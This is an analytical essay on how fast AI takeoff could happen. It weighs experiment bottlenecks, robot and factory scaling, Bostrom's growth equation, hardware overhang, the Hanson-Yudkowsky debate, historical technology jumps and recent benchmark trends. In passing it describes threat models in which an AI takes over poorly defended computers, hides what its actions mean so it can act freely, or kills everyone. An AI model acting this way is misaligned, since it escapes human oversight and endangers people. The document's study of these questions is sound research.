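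*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more out of it, run many at once, and do the most useful ones first. A better scientist might learn from ten experiments what a worse one would learn from a thousand. If each experiment takes a month and they run one after another, a thousand would take 83 years and ten would take ten months. If the ten could run at the same time, they would take one month. But the total time can't be shorter than the longest experiment that is still necessary.

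The same reply cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up despite such waits. Its list of inventions from those six years includes radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than usual, a figure it describes as subjective. Doing a year's work in half a day would require research to be 730 times faster.

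AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, offers some evidence for each side. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which the Forethought researchers say would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. Computers can therefore do most of the protein-folding step in the story that Kelly mocked. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining in the laboratory.

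The Forethought researchers expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics least. They argue that a slow field need not hold back the rest, because overall progress depends on the average across fields. If half of all fields go 100 times faster and the other half keep their old pace, average progress is about 50 times faster. That average is the right measure for science as a whole, but a single project, such as building a better chip, is still limited by its slow steps. If the steps that took half the project's time go 100 times faster and the rest keep their old pace, the project goes only about twice as fast, by Amdahl's law.

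They also allow for experiments by assuming that a century of progress in a decade would take ten times more thinking than their simple model requires. Even their cautious forecast, in which research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far exceeds that requirement. This assumes that extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, which Kelly disputes. The assumption seems right where better planning makes some experiments unnecessary, but wrong where the result depends on waiting for a particular cell to age. A century in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so one night would bring five days of progress.

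### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Knowing how to build something isn't enough to change the world with it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Software can spread almost at once, but somebody still has to make each robot from physical parts.

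They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months, but they doubt the trend is reliable because the base is so small. The world made about 570,000 industrial robot arms, a more mature product, and at the recent rate their production takes about eight years to double. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Parts also limit production. A humanoid needs precise gearboxes at its joints, and the world's current output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

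If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that build robots. A superintelligence running the expansion might do much better, but it would start with the same factories and gearbox shortage.

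*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow in the longer run if machines did all the work, including making more machines. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. Binder calculates from these the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if their output went into growth instead of consumption. Today's economy can't grow that fast because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories. With robot workers, Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction time.

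Getting there would take longer, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. His tables describe American production methods from 2017, which firms designed around human workers, so he thinks the maximum growth rate is higher than they imply. But at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

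Binder also considers tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Amdahl's law gives the same 20-fold limit when 5% of a job can't be sped up, but Binder's limit applies to the economy's output rather than the speed of a job.

There is also a case for much faster growth. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources would set. They describe three phases: people working under the direction of AI, then machines that reproduce without human help, and finally manufacturing that places individual atoms.

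Living things show that physics allows very fast reproduction. A fruit fly has eyes, muscles, wings and a brain, and it grows from egg to adult in about ten days on rotting fruit. Since a female can lay hundreds of eggs, a population with enough food can double within a few days. A population of the gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes under ideal conditions.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in 12 hours |
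|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot production, recent trend | 6 months | 0.2% |
| Fully automated economy, Binder's estimate | About 1 year | 0.1% |
| Physical economy, fast case discussed at Forethought | 1 week | 5% |
| *E. coli* in ideal conditions | 20 minutes | 69-billion-fold |

Starting from one cell, the bacteria would weigh less than a tenth of a gram by morning, and they would soon run out of food. Organisms also reproduce from nearby materials that are easy to digest, while a robot factory needs steel, electricity and chips from many other factories. The comparison shows that weekly doubling doesn't break any law of nature, but not that anybody, however intelligent, could design machines that achieve it soon.

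### A takeoff inside computers

These limits on factories don't rule out an overnight takeoff, which could happen entirely inside existing computers. Its speed would then be limited by AI research itself, such as the time needed to train and test a new model. The physical economy might take years to catch up. It could also change before any such takeoff, since Binder's calculation assumes no superintelligence.

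Some changes to the world need no new factories. Within hours, a new superintelligence could write software, send messages, move money and operate any machine it could reach over a network. It could also hire or persuade people to act for it, and so get physical work done long before there were enough robots. Kelly's forecast of "not much" is reasonable for cancer research the next morning, but much less safe for anything that already runs on software.

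## How could one machine go far beyond human level in a night?

An overnight takeoff inside existing computers would need software that improves itself. Yudkowsky called such a program a "seed AI". It understands its own design well enough to improve it, so it can start with modest abilities and end up with far greater ones than its makers could have programmed. He originally hoped to build one. His organisation, the Singularity Institute, was asking for money in 2006 to create a self-improving AI, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of his debate with Hanson.

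The strongest case for a one-night takeoff runs as follows:

1. A machine becomes good enough at AI design to improve its own software.
2. The improved machine is a better designer, so the next improvement comes more easily.
3. Plenty of computing power already exists, so the machine can run a great many copies of itself, or one much larger version, as soon as the software is ready.
4. Nothing in this loop has to wait for a person.

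Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that the loop would start only when a machine could do AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. The ability to edit its own code would not be enough. He expected a machine to reach this level at about the time it could handle whatever people can, and he thought "the real FOOM" would begin then. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours.

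One reader objected in the comments that the machine's program would probably be short and already close to its best form. Most of its mind would be learned numbers and connections, which it might not be able to reorganise. That is a fair description of today's language models. A model might rewrite its own training program in minutes, but the change has no effect until the new program has trained something. Another reader replied that if the machine can write a better AI, it doesn't matter whether it calls that AI "self". Repeated improvement would then still be possible, but each round would include the time needed to train a successor.

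### The argument in premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity*. He calls a machine of human-level intelligence AI, and a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person AI+. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
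3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a deliberate ban, or machines with no inclination to build successors.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Programmers can usually improve a program, whereas ordinary reproduction, which also creates human-level minds, can't be extended to give parents a much more intelligent child. To get from AI+ to AI++, he assumes that a more intelligent designer is at least proportionally better at designing intelligent machines. If a machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor can then do at least as well, and so on. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations.

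Chalmers's premises don't specify how long a generation lasts. He takes "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows a takeoff that lasts most of a human lifetime. For 73 generations to fit into a 12-hour night, each would have to last about ten minutes.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained, very rapid growth in intelligence is extraordinary and that its defenders have offered too little evidence for it. Chalmers had pointed out that a relatively small advantage in ability let Alan Turing come up with a computer, where an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that one such jump is little evidence that dozens more would follow. He gives general reasons to expect the gains to shrink, including that good ideas get harder to find and that a single slow part can hold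 up the rest. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades, while the performance it supports, such as the ratings of chess programs, has grown roughly in a straight line.

Yudkowsky had already discussed the chess example in *Hard Takeoff*. People seem to gain chess rating points roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, whereas a program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more time for the same gains. He found this natural because Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched the moves, while Kasparov searched the regularities in the game. A machine that understood AI theory would be more like Kasparov, so it need not face the steeply diminishing returns of brute-force search.

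This is a good answer about chess but a weaker one about research. Human researchers understand their subjects as well, and they still run into diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has taken more and more research labour, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Effort divided by difficulty

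Bostrom put the disagreement into a single equation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

A system's intelligence, I, rises at the rate dI/dt = O/R. Here O is optimisation power, the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent, and R is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve.

Before Bostrom's crossover, people supply most of the effort. Afterwards the machine does, so suppose that effort is proportional to its intelligence: O = cI, where c is a constant. If the difficulty stays the same, then

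dI/dt = (c/R) × I, and so I = I₀ × e^(ct/R),

where I₀ is the intelligence at the start and t is the time since then. This is exponential growth, with a doubling every 0.69 × R/c. Yudkowsky compared it to money in bonds. Someone who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, while someone who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth.

Now suppose the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, where k is another constant. The two I's cancel, leaving dI/dt = c/k. The machine becomes a better designer, but its task gets harder at the same rate, so its intelligence rises in a straight line. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows even though the machine keeps improving.

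These cases can look identical at first. In the table, the first doubling takes one hour in every row.

| Difficulty of improvement | Form of growth | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | 10 hours |
| Proportional to intelligence | Straight line | 6 weeks |
| Proportional to the square of intelligence | Slowing | 38 years |

An observer who saw only the first hour could not tell whether a takeoff would finish in one night or last longer than a career. If the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, growth is even faster than exponential. The equation treats intelligence as a quantity that one can measure and double, but nobody has a unit that gives "1,000 times the starting intelligence" a definite meaning. The figures therefore illustrate how the equation behaves and are not forecasts.

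Bostrom expected the effort put into improving AI to rise steeply after it reached human level, and the difficulty of improving it to stay low for long enough to matter. *Superintelligence 6* lays out his reasoning as ten numbered claims but describes the argument as unconvincing. The most disputed claim concerns the crossover, the point after which an AI drives most of its own improvement. It holds that either the crossover is near when AI reaches human level, or progress will be explosive even before the crossover.

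A rough calculation about Google in the same guide shows how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its work and reaches its next improvement about 0.05% sooner. Even instant searches would save only 0.5%. An AI that did nearly all the research on its successor would speed up its own development far more with each improvement, so the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how completely AI takes over the research.

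More effort doesn't reliably bring faster progress either. The guide compares government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how the technology improved, and finds surprisingly little relationship. The ten claims also lead only to a takeoff "within minutes to years". Bostrom's argument doesn't provide the estimates of c and R needed to choose the short end of that range.

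### Is a human pace unlikely?

Yudkowsky thought he could rule out the middle of the range without any such estimate, because he expected a self-improving AI either to get stuck or to race ahead. A soft takeoff would require diminishing returns to exactly balance the feedback, and he saw no reason why they should. A summary of his post from the day before, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the chance of anything like human-scale progress "unbelievably low". He compared people's expectations about the pace of AI to their expectations about temperature, since we live in a narrow, comfortable band and easily forget that most of the universe is much hotter or colder.

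In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky said that jumps, bottlenecks and sudden gains in resources made it impossible to predict the course of a hard takeoff mathematically. One reader asked how he could then say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Another later pointed out that the growth rate in the compound-interest equation can have any value. A machine that doubles its intelligence every year follows the same law as one that doubles it every minute, and no special value separates fast from slow.

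The temperature comparison also leaves out the starting point. People are already doing AI research at a human pace. Improvements in software alone currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues use. An AI that gradually takes over the work starts at that pace. It may accelerate from there, even enormously, but its growth rate isn't drawn at random from everything physics allows.

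To become 1,000 times more capable in a 12-hour night, a machine would have to double its capability every 72 minutes. That is about 2,700 times faster than training efficiency now doubles. The strongest reason to think such a speed-up is possible is the amount of hardware that would already be available.

### Copies and spare computers

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that new software can use at once. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements to itself would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a large number legally. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster, but each later improvement would have a larger effect because it would run on all the extra machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which sustains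 a chain reaction beyond a certain size even though each atom behaves as it did before. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

A tenfold speed-up alone would cut the fifty years to five. To finish in 12 hours, the AI would have to work about 36,500 times faster than before, so improvements that build on one another would have to make it another 3,650 times faster. Extra hardware could start this process, but it would not provide most of the speed-up.

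A large developer in 2026 wouldn't need to steal anything. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company's computers could do the work of if a model matched human experts at today's running costs. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one person's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would cover the daily work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. A day's work could easily take ten times more or fewer tokens, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

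In a 12-hour night, 20 million such workers would do 10 million days of research. A company with 2,000 human researchers, each working 250 days a year, would need 20 years to do as much. The night's work would equal 2 years of the company's research labour at the bottom of the range and 200 years at the top.

The progress this would bring depends on how well research divides among so many workers. Suppose 2,000 people now double the efficiency of AI software every 4.5 months, and 20 million copies, 10,000 times as many researchers, replace them overnight. The table leaves out any rise in difficulty and any further growth in the number of copies.

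| Speed-up from 10,000 times as many researchers | One doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 100 times | 1.4 days | 2 weeks |
| 10 times | 2 weeks | 4.5 months |

The top row shows an overnight takeoff, using numbers that are not far-fetched. It assumes that 20 million researchers never duplicate one another's work, wait for a result or run short of computers for experiments. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort and the computing power that experiments use among the factors that could hold back an intelligence explosion. The bottom row uses Yudkowsky's guess about what 10,000 times the resources might achieve.

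Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, doubts the idea of an overhang because it seems implausible that developers would "leave money on the table" by building a promising AI on modest hardware. They would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get, so there would be no large reserve to expand into. This seems right about the years before the AI is finished, since today's developers train their best models on enormous numbers of chips.

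But a developer can use every chip it has and still end up with an overhang, because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per internal number for each token, and writing a token takes about two. Suppose a company spends three months training a model on 15 trillion tokens. The same chips could start running copies the day training ends, and over the next three months those copies could write up to 45 trillion tokens, enough for a million researchers at Chan and colleagues' rate. The real number would be smaller, because chips usually work less efficiently when writing than when training.

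The chips are already in use, though. A company that used them all for research would have to stop serving its customers, and chips running AI researchers can't run those researchers' experiments at the same time.

Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI could become much more capable by rapidly reading the internet. This second reserve, which he called a content overhang, is now largely gone. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter asked why such a machine would not have read most of the internet already, on the way to human level. Developers have since built language models that do the reading first.

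Even a huge number of copies would not make a machine more intelligent. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that four chimpanzees cannot replace a person. Similarly, a thousand scientists who have together read every paper in a field are not equivalent to one who has read them all and can see the connections. A million copies of a human-level AI might therefore behave like a very large university. To become a superintelligence overnight, they would have to work together to find a better design and put it into use.

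### Thousands of small insights

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their blog posts from late 2008 and a transcript of a later in-person debate, Hanson doubted that there was a single "better design" to find. He began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to develop a set of tools for improving tools, keep the best versions for itself, and use them to make still better ones until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked his readers what would persuade them to invest.

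Hanson thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team produced the mouse, and in 1968 it gave a famous demonstration of the device along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen unusually early what computers would make possible, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that this was because tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

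Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and a seed AI to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources. A better mouse saves an engineer a few seconds but doesn't change the engineer's brain. When an AI improves its own methods of thinking, it uses those improved methods to make the next improvement.

In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still doubted that any architectural innovation would be powerful enough to let one small team take over the world within a few weeks.

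Events since then favour Hanson on several points but not all. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares their incidental predictions with what happened. Yudkowsky was right that AI was likely to arrive before computer emulations of human brains, and that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was a dead end.

But he expected different AI systems to be built so differently that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, and they did: most leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. People can even merge some networks by averaging their internal numbers. A commenter on the review said this may work only for networks that share a starting point and the early part of their training, and most large models don't share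 these.

Yudkowsky also expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power. In the debate he estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. If so, a machine in a basement could become superintelligent overnight without acquiring more hardware. But the breakthroughs that began in 2012 depended on much larger amounts of computing, and the review counts this point in Hanson's favor too.

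These results are strong evidence against a takeoff by the machine in the basement. They are weaker evidence against one in a data centre, which starts with the computing power the basement machine lacked. Whether progress comes from one great insight or thousands of small ones would also matter little to a company with millions of automated researchers, because the copies could look for thousands of small ones at once. Hanson's point about users is harder to answer. If many insights come from people who try a tool for weeks and notice what is wrong with it, adding more builders won't shorten that process.

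### Engineering in hours

Fodor's most general complaint is that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular. For example, Bostrom suggests that the gap between the least and the most intelligent people may be tiny on the scale of all possible minds, so an AI might cross it quickly. Fodor replies that we can't infer the speed of travel from a short distance. A commenter on Fodor's argument thought this went too far, since on any sensible scale a shorter distance should usually take less time. That seems right, but the shorter time might still be one year instead of ten.

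Fodor also finds nothing in the history of science or engineering to suggest that people could take an AI from clearly below human level to clearly above it in days. Bostrom can't appeal to the powers of a superintelligence here, because none exists until the work is done, and the project starts with only human-level ability. The estimate of 20 million copies is a partial answer, because no engineering project has ever had that much human-level ability, working at a higher speed and without sleep.

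It doesn't address Fodor's more practical points. An advanced AI will probably have many parts, and getting them to work together takes trial and error. Some calculations don't divide easily among many processors, so adding hardware may first require inventing and testing a new method. Even if no person is involved, the tests take time. The largest are the training runs for new models, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A one-night takeoff would have to avoid a run that long, perhaps by repeatedly improving a model that has already been trained or by making training far more efficient. How far either method can go is unknown.

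Machines have sometimes gone from useless to superhuman at a task in less than a day. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, began with only the rules of chess and surpassed one of the best existing chess programs after about four hours of playing against itself. It could learn this fast because a computer can play a game of chess very quickly, the rules determine who has won, and thousands of processors could play at once. Its designers had already spent years working out how such a program should learn, and the four hours of play made AlphaZero better at chess but no better at designing a successor.

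## Would there be a sudden jump, or weaker systems first?

AlphaZero learned chess quickly, but other programs had already been beating the best human players for twenty years. Vinge expected a hard takeoff to come "without obvious precursors". If weaker systems came first, an overnight takeoff would still be possible, because the final improvements could come very quickly. But it would be less likely, because people would probably have already used the weaker systems to make many of the easy improvements.

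### Slightly worse versions

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build it first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already changed. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

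This argument assumes that a system's value rises fairly smoothly with its quality, which Yudkowsky disputes. In a commentary on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepts that people can always find precursors afterwards. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but at that point it produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none was an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also doubts that any company older than Amazon had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much.

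Yudkowsky gives several reasons why an AI with nearly all of its successor's technology might have very little of its effect:

- Small technical changes can bring large gains in performance. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing methods but broke the trend in how well computers played Go.
- The surroundings can have thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean has a reason to behave well, while one that can hide everything is free to act.
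- A precursor might only help with a dozen experiments inside a laboratory, while the next version might be good enough to rebuild itself.

He also expected laws and institutions to keep weaker AI from mattering much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds.

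Both sides can find examples like these, so it helps to have a count.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in past technology. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one they chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and gathered historical figures for it.

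The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump came 95 years early. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend, because almost any new record can look like a jump when the data are patchy.

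A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology found 88 jumps of at least 10 years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of the large jumps were also clear departures from the trend, and those 14 came from ten events.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
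| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
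| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, clear jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. These figures are more like upper limits than typical rates, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to jump.

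In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that jumps were most common in individual features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A feature can jump when people sacrifice other goals for it. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air but was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city.

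Even a useful invention could at first be worse than older methods in some ways. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. These cases fit Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people most want to buy. Nuclear weapons fit it much less well. Earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

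Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect fast progress to continue.

The study covered two trends in AI, and neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the modern AI boom, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend was very short.

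However, measuring jumps in years of usual progress makes sudden gains look small in a fast-moving field. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for training efficiency, a thousandfold gain takes less than four years. If an AI made that gain in one night, the historical study's method would not count it as even a moderate jump. The historical record is therefore good evidence that centuries' worth of progress rarely arrives at once, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a few years' worth could.

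### How a smooth rise can look like a jump

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at up to about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Engineers gradually increased the range and speed of aeroplanes, but this did not affect the transatlantic record until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so crossed about four times as fast as the best liners.

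According to Grace, someone watching the right trends could have predicted the similar jump in the speed record in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must go extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and once rockets were fast enough to cross an ocean, the record was bound to jump.

Tests of AI can behave the same way when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and one mistake spoils the answer. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of solving the problem is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. Now suppose developers halve e every two months.

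| Month | Chance of a mistake at each step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | Practically none |
| 4 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 3% | 5% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.75% | 47% |
| 12 | 0.38% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 98% |

The improvement in each step is perfectly regular, but the last column barely changes for four months and then rises from 5% to 69% over the next six. This simplified calculation ignores that real problems vary in length and that a good model can catch some of its own mistakes.

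The example also helps locate the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. They could agree that ability rises smoothly and still disagree about whether its effects on the world follow the middle column or the last one. The effects will be gradual if half a job is worth about half as much as the whole, and sudden if the job is worthless until it is free of mistakes.

### What happened from 2023 to 2026

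Recent test scores have risen much like those in the last column. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

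ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it scored the best model at 0.50%. By September the best like-for-like score had risen to 62.7%, with an intermediate step in July, when Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%.

Broad measures rose much more evenly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The leading model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. That is close to the 14 or 15 points a year Epoch reports since 2024, even though scores on both single tests shot up in the same 13 months. The index began rising faster in 2024, but without a leap. Combining many tests hides jumps in any one of them, so a smooth index doesn't prove that every important ability improves smoothly.

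In mathematics, weaker systems came first and were easy to see. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models began to solve open research problems early in 2026, and by that autumn OpenAI claimed that one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel grants that the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, and that AI has shown little ability to ask important new questions.

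This record counts against Vinge's phrase, at least for language models. Weaker systems came first, the public used them widely, and AI companies now use them in their own research. Yudkowsky seems to have overestimated how much laws would hold back weaker AI, since a chatbot or a programming assistant can reach users without the approval a vaccine needs.

He was closer to right about economic growth. World output still grows by around 3% a year. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff includes a doubling of output in four years, which would require growth of about 19% a year. That doubling could still come before the most powerful systems do. Nothing in these three and a half years happened overnight, but in that time AI's mathematical ability went from a curiosity to something professionals might use.

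### A brain in a box

All of this evidence comes from language models and similar systems, and a new kind of AI might not follow the same pattern. The best current argument for a jump rests on that possibility. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like AI that nobody has yet invented. Byrnes, who works on the safety of such systems, relies on four premises:

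1. Language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them.
2. A simpler and much more powerful way of learning exists, because the human brain uses one.
3. Once somebody finds it, it will need very little compute.
4. Once it does anything impressive, very little further research will turn it into a superintelligence.

He doesn't argue for the first premise in this essay, but he does say that to count as fully general, a language model would have to start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help.

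For the second premise, Byrnes points to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain, so he thinks the basic method of learning can't be very complicated. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same unmodified brain design. Byrnes expects one AI design to be just as flexible, so that a copy could learn a new job without its developers gathering special training data.

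He guesses that an AI with human ability and speed would need about the computing power of one gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and to train a system from scratch to adult human level in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford that.

The fourth premise matters most for the speed of takeoff. Byrnes thinks the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he expects them to become much harder to improve once they have learned what people know. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so most of the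 difficulty would come before the first impressive results. After that, developers could make it larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes estimates that the new kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points, perhaps within the same week. This period starts before the AI reaches human level, so the takeoff itself would be shorter. He separately estimates, with little confidence, that the takeoff would start in "probably 5 to 25 years".

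Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. In Bostrom's equation, the machine's intelligence would rise quickly even with constant effort, because the difficulty of improving it would be low. An AI that could do research would only speed up the last part of an already short process. The resulting superintelligence wouldn't know everything at first, but Byrnes imagines it studying an unfamiliar subject for a day and surpassing the world's experts.

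### Would the new kind of AI also start out weak?

One objection, in the spirit of Christiano, is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money is at stake. But he replies that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that mathematicians have not solved the Riemann Hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that people can miss things, but suitcase wheels, unlike AI methods, never had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for them.

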